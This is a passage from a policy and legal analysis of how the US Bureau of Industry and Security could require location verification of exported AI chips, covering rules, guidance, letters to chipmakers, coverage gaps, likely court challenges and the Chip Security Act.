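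A mandate would, in principle, cover more buyers than a voluntary offer. A growing cloud company would probably accept the offer, but a front company planning a single large purchase would not. This gap matters less provided every other license-free route is closed or tightly capped, because the front company would then have to apply for a license, and BIS could examine the company closely and impose location checks as a condition. BIS could also concentrate its inspections on buyers that had declined the offer.

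Burga's case for incentives over mandates is weaker for location checks than for other features, because he accepts that BIS could reasonably require timing checks on all exported chips.

An offer can cover chips the buyer already owns more easily than a license condition or a mandate can. A condition normally covers only the chips in that license, and a mandate for chips delivered years ago would be open to challenge. But BIS could grant validated status only to companies that verify every advanced chip they have, including those bought earlier. A Malaysian company that wanted faster approval for 10,000 more chips, for example, would first have to show where the 10,000 it already owned were. The Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly count already extended to a buyer's parent companies and subsidiaries.

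## Rules and letters that cover many exports at once, and the chips they miss

A license condition binds only the parties to one license, and an offer of easier approval affects only the buyers who accept it. BIS can also act on every exporter of a chip at once by publishing a rule, requiring companies to report or keep records, issuing guidance on what existing rules mean, or writing directly to a chipmaker. Rules and reporting duties can bind a whole industry, while guidance and letters are quicker but have less effect.

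### Publishing a rule

BIS drafts a rule, usually in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. If the rule is significant, the White House budget office reviews it. BIS then publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Once in force, the rule binds every exporter, including companies BIS doesn't know about.

Most agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing a rule, but ECRA exempts BIS from that step. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the act to issue the 132-page November 2026 rule without prior notice and comment. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Companies can ask BIS to change a provision, but they must comply in the meantime.

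How quickly BIS issues a rule depends mostly on how much the White House wants it. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and BIS had a rule in force by January 15. The remote access rule was slower. In August 2026 the government expected to share it with industry as soon as September, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, but BIS didn't publish it until November 19. A location verification rule would probably take longer than the H200 rule did, because BIS would first have to decide which methods count.

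BIS can also reverse a rule quickly. It published its rule on the subsidiaries of Entity List companies on September 30, 2025, and suspended it from November 10 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Six weeks is too short to set up landmarks and update the software on a few hundred thousand chips. Companies that expected a similar reversal might put off the work.

BIS could write a location verification rule as a license requirement with an exemption. For example, it could require a license to ship advanced chips to Thailand unless the buyer's chips pass a regular timing check. It could instead order all exporters and chip owners to run the checks. BIS has written many license requirements with exemptions, but a direct order would depend on ECRA's general wording about compliance measures.

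### Requiring reports or records

A reporting rule would leave companies free to ship chips but require them to tell BIS where the chips are. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, both think tanks, proposed such a rule in 2025. Companies would report any change of location or ownership that involved a foreign place or company and more than 100 items under entry 4A090, which covers servers. They would have to report within a month of the start of the transaction, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. BIS would keep the reports in a database.

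With eight chips in each server, 100 servers hold 800 chips. A smuggler could stay under the limit by moving 99 servers at a time, so BIS would need to add up each company's transactions over a year.

A smuggler also wouldn't report. The database would still help, because if a server turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could start investigating with its last reported owner. Prosecutors could also charge the failure to report. But the reports would contain only what companies chose to tell BIS. To check them, the agency would also need to require location results for at least a sample of chips.

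The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires reports on some lawful shipments. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) explains that exporters must notify BIS before sending certain less powerful chips to China, even as commercial samples.

An agency must also get clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it imposes a reporting duty that collects the same information from ten or more people. This normally involves two rounds of public comment totaling 90 days, though the office can grant emergency clearance. Without clearance, the government can't punish anyone for failing to answer. ECRA's exemption from notice and comment doesn't remove the clearance requirement.

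A recordkeeping duty would be lighter. Exporters already have to keep records of their transactions for five years, and BIS could require them to keep the results of location checks too. BIS would request those results only when it had a reason to, which would suit an enforcement unit that already has more leads than it can handle. But it wouldn't learn that a chip was missing unless it requested the results.

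### Issuing guidance

Guidance explains what BIS thinks the existing rules mean. BIS can post it on its website the day it is ready. Guidance can't create a new offense, so an exporter that ignores it breaks the law only by also breaking the rule it explains.

The guidance of May 31, 2026 shows the speed and limits of such guidance. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the company received them outside those countries. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

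On May 29, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips freely through their foreign subsidiaries. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a notice of about a page, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirming that the 2023 license requirement still applied.

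BIS was able to settle the question in a weekend because it had a regulation to interpret. It has no regulation on location verification, so guidance could only recommend the checks. The May guidance also shows why a location check would not detect every violation. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters can't rely solely on the recipient's location. A server could pass a timing check in Singapore every day and still be there unlawfully if a Chinese company's subsidiary bought it without a license.

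Guidance can have some indirect force by identifying warning signs that oblige a seller to inquire. In May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs for AI chips, including a buyer that can't show that its data center has enough power and cooling. BIS could expand the list to include buyers that refuse location checks or whose earlier chips have stopped responding. An exporter that shipped more chips without asking why would then find it harder to deny "knowledge" of diversion if the chips ended up in China.

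This would be an easy first step that BIS could take immediately. But an honest buyer may refuse the checks for fear of hackers, so a refusal is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the disappearance of chips the buyer already had. The exporter could address this concern by sending an inspector instead.

Grunewald and Fist also want BIS to work with chip companies on voluntary measures, such as verifying customers' addresses, auditing distributors and banning resale by contract. Companies would write detailed plans and share them confidentially with BIS and congressional committees, and BIS would periodically check that the companies were following the plans. The researchers acknowledge that such measures work only if companies support them.

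### Writing to a chipmaker

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a company that specified exports now need a license. It can send one under several parts of the EAR, each covering a particular use, such as military use in China or use in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in that use. An official can give the notice by telephone but must follow up in writing within two working days. The company must stop the shipments at once or apply for a license, and it faces the ordinary penalties if it ships anyway.

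BIS has used these letters against Nvidia several times. On August 26, 2022, the government told the company that it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, effective immediately. Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors five days later and said it could affect about $400 million in sales that quarter. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license to export the H20, which it had designed to comply with the published limits. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result.

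A less famous notice is more relevant to location verification because it covered places other than China and Russia. In 2023 the government told Nvidia that some A100 and H100 products needed a license for certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. BIS could presumably send a similar private notice for the next country where smugglers set up shell companies, and then require location checks as a condition of each license.

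A letter can't order Nvidia to write location software, because BIS may use it only to say that a license is required. But that requirement could still be effective pressure, because BIS could offer to withdraw the letter, or to approve applications quickly, once Nvidia required the affected buyers to use its monitoring software.

A letter's main weakness is that it binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which export the finished machines. BIS would have to write to each server maker, and it can't write to a small reseller it doesn't know about. Rival companies may also face different rules for similar chips, and outsiders may never learn a letter's terms unless the recipient is a listed company that has to tell its investors.

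BIS has tended to use letters until it can publish a rule. The 2022 letter came six weeks before the October 2022 controls. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Commerce had written to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, to stop shipments of certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set rules for chip factories and packaging companies generally. It would be sensible for BIS to handle location verification the same way, sending letters to cover the riskiest routes while it works out a rule.

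### What the November 2026 rule covers

The November 2026 rule, which officials outside Commerce wrote, is the best recent example of how much BIS can do in a single document. Its two main parts are a control on data centers that serve Chinese companies and a license requirement for five countries.

The data center control applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The performance score of an Nvidia H100 is about 15,800, so the limit is

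12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

That would fill about 95 servers. The conversion is consistent with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which treats 790 million units as roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer of them would reach the limit.

A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centers. BIS anticipated this and combines the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. BIS counts unconnected sites separately, but training one large model across them would be much harder. The control exempts recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

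The license requirement for a later change of use applies even if the data center wasn't a party to the original sale. If a site near Kuala Lumpur starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the fact that a Taiwanese company built the servers doesn't exempt it. BIS normally exempts some foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption isn't available here.

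The commerce secretary can add other countries to the five (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can respond quickly if smugglers move to a sixth country. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

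To use the exemption for US-headquartered buyers, exporters must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor its list of the main changes mentions location verification, and Morrison Foerster's overview doesn't either. BIS is very unlikely to have left such a large new duty out of its summary, so it evidently chose to address diversion through licenses, reports and checks on customers.

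### Remote access without a new law

The rule also shows how BIS can regulate something its existing powers don't seem to cover. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would have closed this gap by giving BIS power over remote access.

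BIS acted without waiting for the bill. It regulated the shipment of the chip to the data center, which everyone agrees is an export, and made the need for a license depend on who would use the chip. It did not declare that renting out a chip was an export. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it.

The bill would still have given BIS more authority. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody exports them, so an export license requirement doesn't apply. The rule also leaves out rentals below the threshold. BIS got much of what the bill's supporters wanted, but only for computing power that it could connect to a shipment or a later transfer abroad.

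The same method could work for location verification. ECRA doesn't explicitly authorize BIS to order a data center to prove where its chips are, but BIS can require a license to ship chips to a data center that refuses to do so. The Chip Security Act's failure to pass would be no more of an obstacle than the remote access bill's failure was.

The comparison is imperfect because training a model for a Chinese company is plainly an end use, and BIS has long based controls on end uses. Running a data center without location checks leaves BIS with less evidence about the chips but doesn't change how they are used. BIS would therefore do better to copy the rule's other half, the five-country requirement, which is based on the risk that chips will be diverted from a particular place, and limit the exemption to buyers who verify location.

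### Which chips would still escape

If BIS added location checks to the November rule's license requirements, five groups of chips would still escape or be harder to cover.

| Chips | Position under the November 2026 rule | Could another BIS rule close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold inside the United States | No license needed | Only partly, through records and reports |
| Sent to countries such as Germany | Most buyers need no license | Yes, but allies would object |
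| Sent to US-headquartered buyers in the five countries | No license if the exporter files reports | Yes, easily |
| Already abroad | License needed if the owner, place or use changes, or to keep supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Partly, by withholding new chips |
| Made abroad and never shipped from the United States | Covered if made with American technology | Mostly closed already |

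**Sales inside the United States** are the hardest for BIS to reach. A smuggler can set up a company in Texas, buy servers from an American dealer and export them under a false description. In a case announced in December 2025, federal prosecutors alleged that smugglers had Nvidia chips delivered to American warehouses, where workers relabeled them with a fake brand, "SANDKYAN".

BIS can't require an export license for a sale between two American companies. A dealer already breaks the law if it sells chips to a buyer it knows plans to smuggle them, but most dealers can say they didn't know. BIS could probably require dealers to record and report large sales, since ECRA lets it demand information it needs to enforce its controls. A duty to keep checking the location of every chip in the country would be much harder to defend, because most of those chips will never be exported. Nvidia's own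 monitoring requirement applies to cloud companies outside the United States, so it doesn't cover domestic sales.

**Most buyers in some countries, such as Germany, need no license.** BIS would have to impose a new license requirement on exports to those countries before it could require location verification there. It would have to justify the new requirement as necessary, and allied governments would resist it.

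A narrower rule might cover only large orders or newly founded companies. BIS can tailor its rules to particular buyers. In July 2026, it moved the United Arab Emirates to a more favorable group but created a new system for advanced chips that approves companies individually, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS could also wait for evidence of diversion before adding a country to the five, though some chips would already have been diverted by then.

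The gap for **US-headquartered buyers abroad** would be the easiest to close, because BIS could add location results to the monthly reports that exporters file. But an exporter may have no contact with the chips after delivery, so BIS would have to require the exporter to get the buyer's agreement before shipping.

Large American cloud companies are unlikely to smuggle their own chips. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, which gives smugglers a reason to create a company that appears to be run from the United States. Location checks would make that trick less useful and would be a very small burden on honest cloud companies.

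**Chips already abroad** are hard to cover because BIS mainly regulates shipments and changes, and it has been cautious about going further. In its May guidance, it said bona fide data centers that otherwise follow the EAR did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026) reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without the required license. In a November rule, however, BIS gave data centers already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get licenses, backed by the threat of future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

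The threat of losing future chips is still strong, because most growing data centers want more. BIS could require a license for any shipment to a company that hasn't verified the chips it already owns. It could also borrow a method from its 2025 rule for chip factories. Under that rule, according to the Federal Register, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless the factory overcomes the presumption in one of three ways. BIS could similarly presume that a chip is missing if it hasn't responded for 30 days, and refuse new shipments until the owner produces it or explains its absence. This would suit the timing check, because a failure to respond doesn't prove anything by itself.

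None of this would affect a company that has stopped buying, or the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

BIS reaches **foreign-made chips** through the foreign direct product rule. The rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if companies made it with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them, as almost every advanced chip factory does. Without the rule, these chips might be the largest gap, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and many servers go from Asian factories to Asian buyers without entering the United States.

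For AI chips, the rule used to depend on where the chip was going and who was involved. In 2023 BIS clarified that the rule applied if a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country was the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to shipments anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that extension in November when it rescinded most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Without the extension, the new license requirement for Malaysia could have missed a server flown there from Taiwan and sold to a Malaysian company.

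The remaining gap is chips made without American technology, which BIS can't regulate under its present approach. There are few leading-edge ones today, but strict location checks would give some buyers another reason to look for them.

Enforcement is also harder when neither the seller nor the buyer is American. BIS could make it easier by routing more chips through the United States, as its January 2026 policy does for those bound for China. The laboratory that tests a chip's performance could also record its serial number and confirm that the chip can sign a location request. But routing every server bound for Malaysia through the United States would be slow and expensive, and the manufacturer could do the same work at the factory under an independent auditor's supervision.

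## Whether a location verification rule would survive in court

A company that sued to stop a BIS rule requiring only evidence of chips' location would probably lose. Such a rule might, for example, require data centers near Kuala Lumpur to prove every week that their chips are still there. The company would have a better argument against an order to redesign chips, though even then ECRA leaves it few ways to bring a case. No court appears to have ruled on location verification, so these predictions are based on cases about other subjects.

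Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how a lawsuit against a location verification rule would go. The closest is a note by Shao (2026), a law student at New York University, that compares the Chip Security Act with ECRA. Shao concludes that the bill adds "minimal novel value from a legal standpoint", partly because it sets no penalties and doesn't explain how Commerce would enforce it. But the note is about improving the bill, not about whether BIS could act without a new law.

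### What a company can still challenge

A company that objects to a federal regulation normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. It can argue that the agency skipped public comment, ignored important evidence or misread its own statute. ECRA rules out nearly all of these arguments. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 in the U.S. Code, exempts BIS's work under ECRA from the duty to take comments and from the ordinary provisions for judicial review. Nvidia therefore couldn't win by showing that BIS had exaggerated the amount of smuggling or dismissed the risk of hacking, though these might be its best arguments in an ordinary case.

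The export law that preceded ECRA had the same exemption, but it also stated Congress's intent that agencies should, where practicable, propose new controls for comment before they took effect (the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). Section 4821 has no such statement, but it does require the president to notify congressional committees in advance, according to PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure* (2026). BIS should be careful to give this notice, because a court is more likely to enforce a plain command than a general principle.

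Under an exception to section 4821, BIS must offer a company a formal hearing before fining it, and the company could argue there that the rule was invalid. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave an export penalty ordinary judicial review under an earlier statute, but it is less clear that ECRA allows the same. A defendant in a criminal case could probably also challenge the rule. To bring either challenge, a company would first have to break the rule and risk a fine of twice the value of the sale, or prison for its managers, and few large companies would do that to test a legal theory.

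A company that wants to sue before breaking the rule can argue only that the rule violates the Constitution or that BIS acted plainly beyond the powers Congress gave it. The second argument is called an *ultra vires* claim.

### How hard it is to show that BIS exceeded its powers

Two decisions from July 2022 show how little chance an *ultra vires* claim has under ECRA. In 2017 BIS accused FedEx of assisting 53 unlicensed exports, mostly because its screening software missed buyers whose names didn't exactly match the Entity List. FedEx settled for $500,000 and then sued, arguing that BIS couldn't hold a carrier liable for helping with a violation it didn't know about. The D.C. Circuit ruled against FedEx in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). It held that a challenger must show more than an ordinary mistake in reading the statute; the agency must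 have "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

Eleven days later, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and BIS had put it on the Entity List over forced labor, which the company denied. The company had a respectable legal argument. Under ECRA, Commerce must list foreign persons who threaten American security "pursuant to" certain goals, such as stopping weapons proliferation and terrorism. The company argued that BIS couldn't list anyone for violating human rights because they aren't among those goals, though they appear elsewhere in the act.

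Judge Gregory Katsas answered that nothing in ECRA prohibited BIS from listing companies for other reasons, and that paragraph 16, the catch-all, allowed it. Changji Esquel also relied on standard rules of interpretation, such as the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one. Katsas wrote that such rules can settle close cases but can't establish a "clear and mandatory" prohibition that the statute doesn't contain. The court was deciding whether to suspend the listing while the case continued, so it held only that the company was unlikely to win.

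A location check would be even harder to challenge, because Changji Esquel could at least point to a list of goals that left out human rights. Nothing in ECRA forbids BIS to ask where a chip is. The closest passage is the statement that the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary", but courts usually let the agency judge what is necessary. The ban on license fees is a much clearer limit, and a company could cite its text if BIS charged license applicants for running the landmark servers.

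The Supreme Court has since endorsed this strict approach. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a private company tried to block a license for storing nuclear waste, arguing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The Court replied that challengers can't "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument as an ultra vires claim". A chipmaker that argued ECRA's phrase "measures for compliance" doesn't cover location checks would be making a typical statutory-authority argument.

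An order to redesign chips has less support in ECRA, but the same rule would apply. Congress neither authorized BIS to set design standards for chips nor expressly forbade it. The challenger's best argument would be that designing a chip is so far from exporting one that BIS had acted entirely outside its own field. That argument would be reasonable against an order covering chips sold within the United States, but weak against a rule on which chips may be exported.

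### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog. The majority wrote that executive views could still "inform the judgment of the Judiciary", but not replace it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

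In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies objected when a federal agency made them pay for observers required under a fishery plan, according to ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. BIS might similarly make a data center pay an outside company to check its chips. But the justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the agency could make the companies pay, so the decision is not a precedent against requiring companies to pay for monitoring.

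*Loper Bright* may not apply to BIS. The Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and section 4821 exempts BIS from the relevant part of that law. The D.C. Circuit had also held that an *ultra vires* claim was harder to win than a case under *Chevron*, so overruling *Chevron* doesn't make such a claim easier to win.

A company could reply that the Court also relied on an older principle, from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), that judges decide what the law is. That principle isn't limited to cases under one statute, so it is a good reason to doubt the extra deference that the D.C. Circuit gave BIS's reading of ECRA in 2022. But even without deference, a judge would still have to find a clear prohibition in ECRA before ruling against BIS.

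Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects courts to keep upholding broad security decisions by BIS. The article is about the Entity List, but one of its reasons also applies to location checks. A court that reads a statute independently may still conclude that Congress meant to give the agency discretion. Moloney also discusses a case the government lost, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the Treasury had read the word "property" too broadly in the emergency powers act, even though the case involved national security. However, that act has no equivalent of section 4821, so the court could review the decision in the ordinary way.

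If a court reviewed a location verification rule without deferring to the agency, a demand for evidence should survive, but a direct order to redesign chips would probably fail. The outcome would be hardest to predict for a general rule to switch on an existing function, especially if it applied to owners who never sought a license.

### Major questions and the tariff case

Challengers could use the major questions doctrine against the rule even if vague wording in the statute would otherwise favor the government. When an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, the doctrine requires it to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court has used it to stop a $430 billion cancellation of student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court hasn't settled what counts as vast, or whether the doctrine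 is a special rule or just one tool for finding a statute's best meaning.

The latest major case on the major questions doctrine is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the emergency powers act, which lets a president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the word doesn't include a power to tax. Only three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

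A company fighting location checks could use much of Roberts's reasoning. He rejected the arguments that the doctrine doesn't apply to emergencies and that tariffs are exempt from it because they involve foreign affairs. He also thought it significant that no president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years. BIS has apparently never used ECRA to require location checks by general rule either, but ECRA is only eight years old.

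The majority also rejected the government's argument that a president who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them, a version of "the greater includes the lesser". The justices said that a tax is different in kind from a ban, not just less severe. A chipmaker could similarly argue that the power to block a chip's export is different in kind from the power to dictate its design. That argument is strong against an order to redesign chips but weak against a demand for evidence, because asking where a restricted product went is a normal part of restricting it.

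BIS would have the stronger argument overall, because the case was largely about taxation. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and Roberts limited his point about foreign affairs to that power, writing that "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs", Congress wouldn't give away its tariff power in vague language. A location check raises no revenue. Congress also passed ECRA specifically to control exports, which is what BIS would be using it for.

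Another passage helps BIS a little. The majority distinguished an older trade law that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and described such wording as sweeping. ECRA's catch-all, which allows any other action "as is necessary", is similar but weaker because the test isn't the official's own opinion.

The cost of location checks also matters, since the major questions doctrine is for very large powers. The smallest specific sum that Roberts mentioned from an earlier major questions case was nearly $50 billion, about 4,000 times the highest estimate of the landmark servers' yearly cost. A company would answer that a court should instead count the sales a rule could block. That is fair, and by that measure the kind of rule matters. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that chipmakers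 could deploy the tracking feature in as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. A weekly check with existing hardware doesn't look like a major question, but a rule barring all exports of chips without new hardware from next month begins to look like one, because it could stop most of Nvidia's foreign sales for years.

The division among the justices also helps BIS. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps on the Court. Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, proposed a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine. Kagan's group has generally been skeptical of the doctrine and didn't need it in the tariff case. So perhaps only the other three justices would be likely to use it against an export control. But Kagan's group could still rule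 against BIS based on ECRA's ordinary meaning, the kind of reasoning it used against the tariffs.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that foreign affairs played no independent role in any of the opinions. That is right in that nobody claimed the president could impose tariffs without a statute. But it understates the disagreement over how to read a statute about foreign affairs, which is what would matter for BIS.

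It is also unclear how a company could raise the major questions doctrine in court. The doctrine requires Congress to have clearly authorized the government's action, but a company bringing an *ultra vires* case must show that Congress clearly prohibited it. A company might try to avoid that burden by calling its argument constitutional, since the doctrine rests partly on the separation of powers. But in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Supreme Court refused to treat every claim that an official exceeded a statute as a constitutional claim. The Court hasn't said how to resolve a conflict between the two tests under a law like ECRA, so a company would have some room to argue.

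### Does the debate in Congress suggest that BIS lacks the power?

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, since May 2025. A company challenging the rule would argue that Congress wouldn't need the bill if BIS could already require location verification.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the same kind of argument from Changji Esquel. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of a bill making it a goal of the Entity List to counter serious human rights abuses, and the company said the bill would be pointless if BIS could already list companies for such abuses. The court answered that the bill would settle the legal dispute and would *require* Commerce to list abusers, where existing law only permitted it. It added that a later bill isn't a legitimate guide to what an earlier Congress meant.

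That reasoning fits the Chip Security Act closely. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), provides that "the Secretary shall require" chips to have location verification before export. That wording compels Commerce to act, and members had reason to think it would not act otherwise. The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, "would grant" BIS authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. That grant of authority is better evidence that the bill's supporters saw a gap in existing law.

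Shao writes that the Chip Security Act tries to make up for ECRA's lack of ways to see where chips go after export. A company challenging the rule might quote this, but it describes how BIS has used the statute so far and doesn't show that the statute limits BIS to that.

The company's best reply comes from the major questions cases. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted it against the Environmental Protection Agency that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. So a court that thought location verification was a major question might give the bill some weight. But Congress had rejected the idea in that case over many years, whereas it is still considering this bill after eighteen months. The debate in Congress is therefore weak evidence about BIS's power, and would become stronger only if Congress voted the requirement down.

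### Speech, searches and property

Constitutional claims avoid the strict test for *ultra vires* cases, because section 4821 doesn't stop a court from hearing them. But they look weak against a modest rule, and many of the companies affected couldn't make them. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights abroad, and that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a foreigner's property abroad if he has no real ties to the United States. The Malaysian owner of a data center in Malaysia would probably have little to rely on, though an American cloud company with a data center there would have more.

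A chipmaker could argue that the rule compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Requiring a company to report where its chips are forces it to state a fact, but courts generally accept such requirements for commercial facts. In 2014, for example, the D.C. Circuit upheld mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat. A chipmaker would have a stronger objection to being forced to write the verification software. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 against an order to write code for unlocking an iPhone, but the government withdrew its request before a court decided the point. The argument would be harder for Nvidia to make because it has already written monitoring software. The software was optional at first, but in November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign cloud companies renting out its chips must use it. BIS could avoid most of this objection by letting companies choose how to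 verify location.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and used it to follow him. An American cloud company could compare regular checks on its chips to that tracker, but the comparison is weak because a timing check shows only that a chip is within some hundreds of kilometers of a server, and the company would know about it in advance. A demand for detailed records would be more open to challenge. In 2015, the Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for their guest registers before being punished for refusing it. BIS could easily meet that standard by letting chip owners contest a demand before facing a penalty.

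**Takings.** The government must pay compensation when it takes private property. This is the weakest claim because an owner who has to run location checks keeps the chips and can still use them. The claim would be stronger if BIS destroyed a trade secret by publishing the locations of a company's data centers, but ECRA's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent that disclosure. A company that won would normally get money, not an order striking down the rule.

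FedEx also brought a due process claim. The district court dismissed it because BIS had a rational reason for its strict policy, and FedEx didn't appeal that part of the ruling. Preventing chips from reaching China would almost certainly count as a rational reason too.

### Who would sue?

To bring a case, a company must show that the rule harms it and that a court could fix the harm. Nvidia and the server makers could easily show this if a rule made them install software or blocked their sales. But Nvidia might hesitate to sue, because it needs BIS's approval for every H200 it sells to China and would look odd challenging a location check much like its own. The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly opposed mandatory tracking and could sue on its members' behalf, so that no single company would have to confront its regulator.

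The most sympathetic challenger would be an owner who had never agreed to anything, such as a data center that bought its chips before the rule existed. *Changji Esquel* shows that a foreign company can at least get an *ultra vires* claim heard in an American court. The owner could argue that BIS has no power over mere ownership, but BIS could avoid that argument by withholding future chips instead of imposing fines.

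A company that accepted location checks in return for a license or faster approval would have a much weaker complaint. A company could instead refuse the terms and challenge the denial, but it would be without its chips during the case and would still have to meet the *ultra vires* test.

A company based in Texas, such as a server maker, might sue there in the hope of a friendlier hearing. The D.C. Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in Texas, and the regional appeals court there decided *Van Loon* and had allowed the *ultra vires* claim in the nuclear waste case. But the Supreme Court reversed the nuclear waste decision, and its strict test for *ultra vires* claims also applies in Texas.

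## Acting by agency rule compared with acting by statute

The Chip Security Act would require BIS to use a power it probably already has, and extend it to sales that don't need a license. But successive redrafts gave the Commerce Department more time and discretion but no funding, so the bill now looks more like an instruction to write a rule than a rule itself.

### How the bill changed

The *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, would have given Commerce 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. Commerce would also have studied stronger features, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how smuggled chips work, presumably by slowing them down or switching them off.

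In July 2025, drafters changed the bill's wording on chips from "outfitted with" to "secured by", according to the marked-up text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The new wording let Commerce accept inspections instead of technology, because an inspection can secure a chip without adding anything to it. The drafters also dropped the two most intrusive subjects from the study and added that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require a kill switch.

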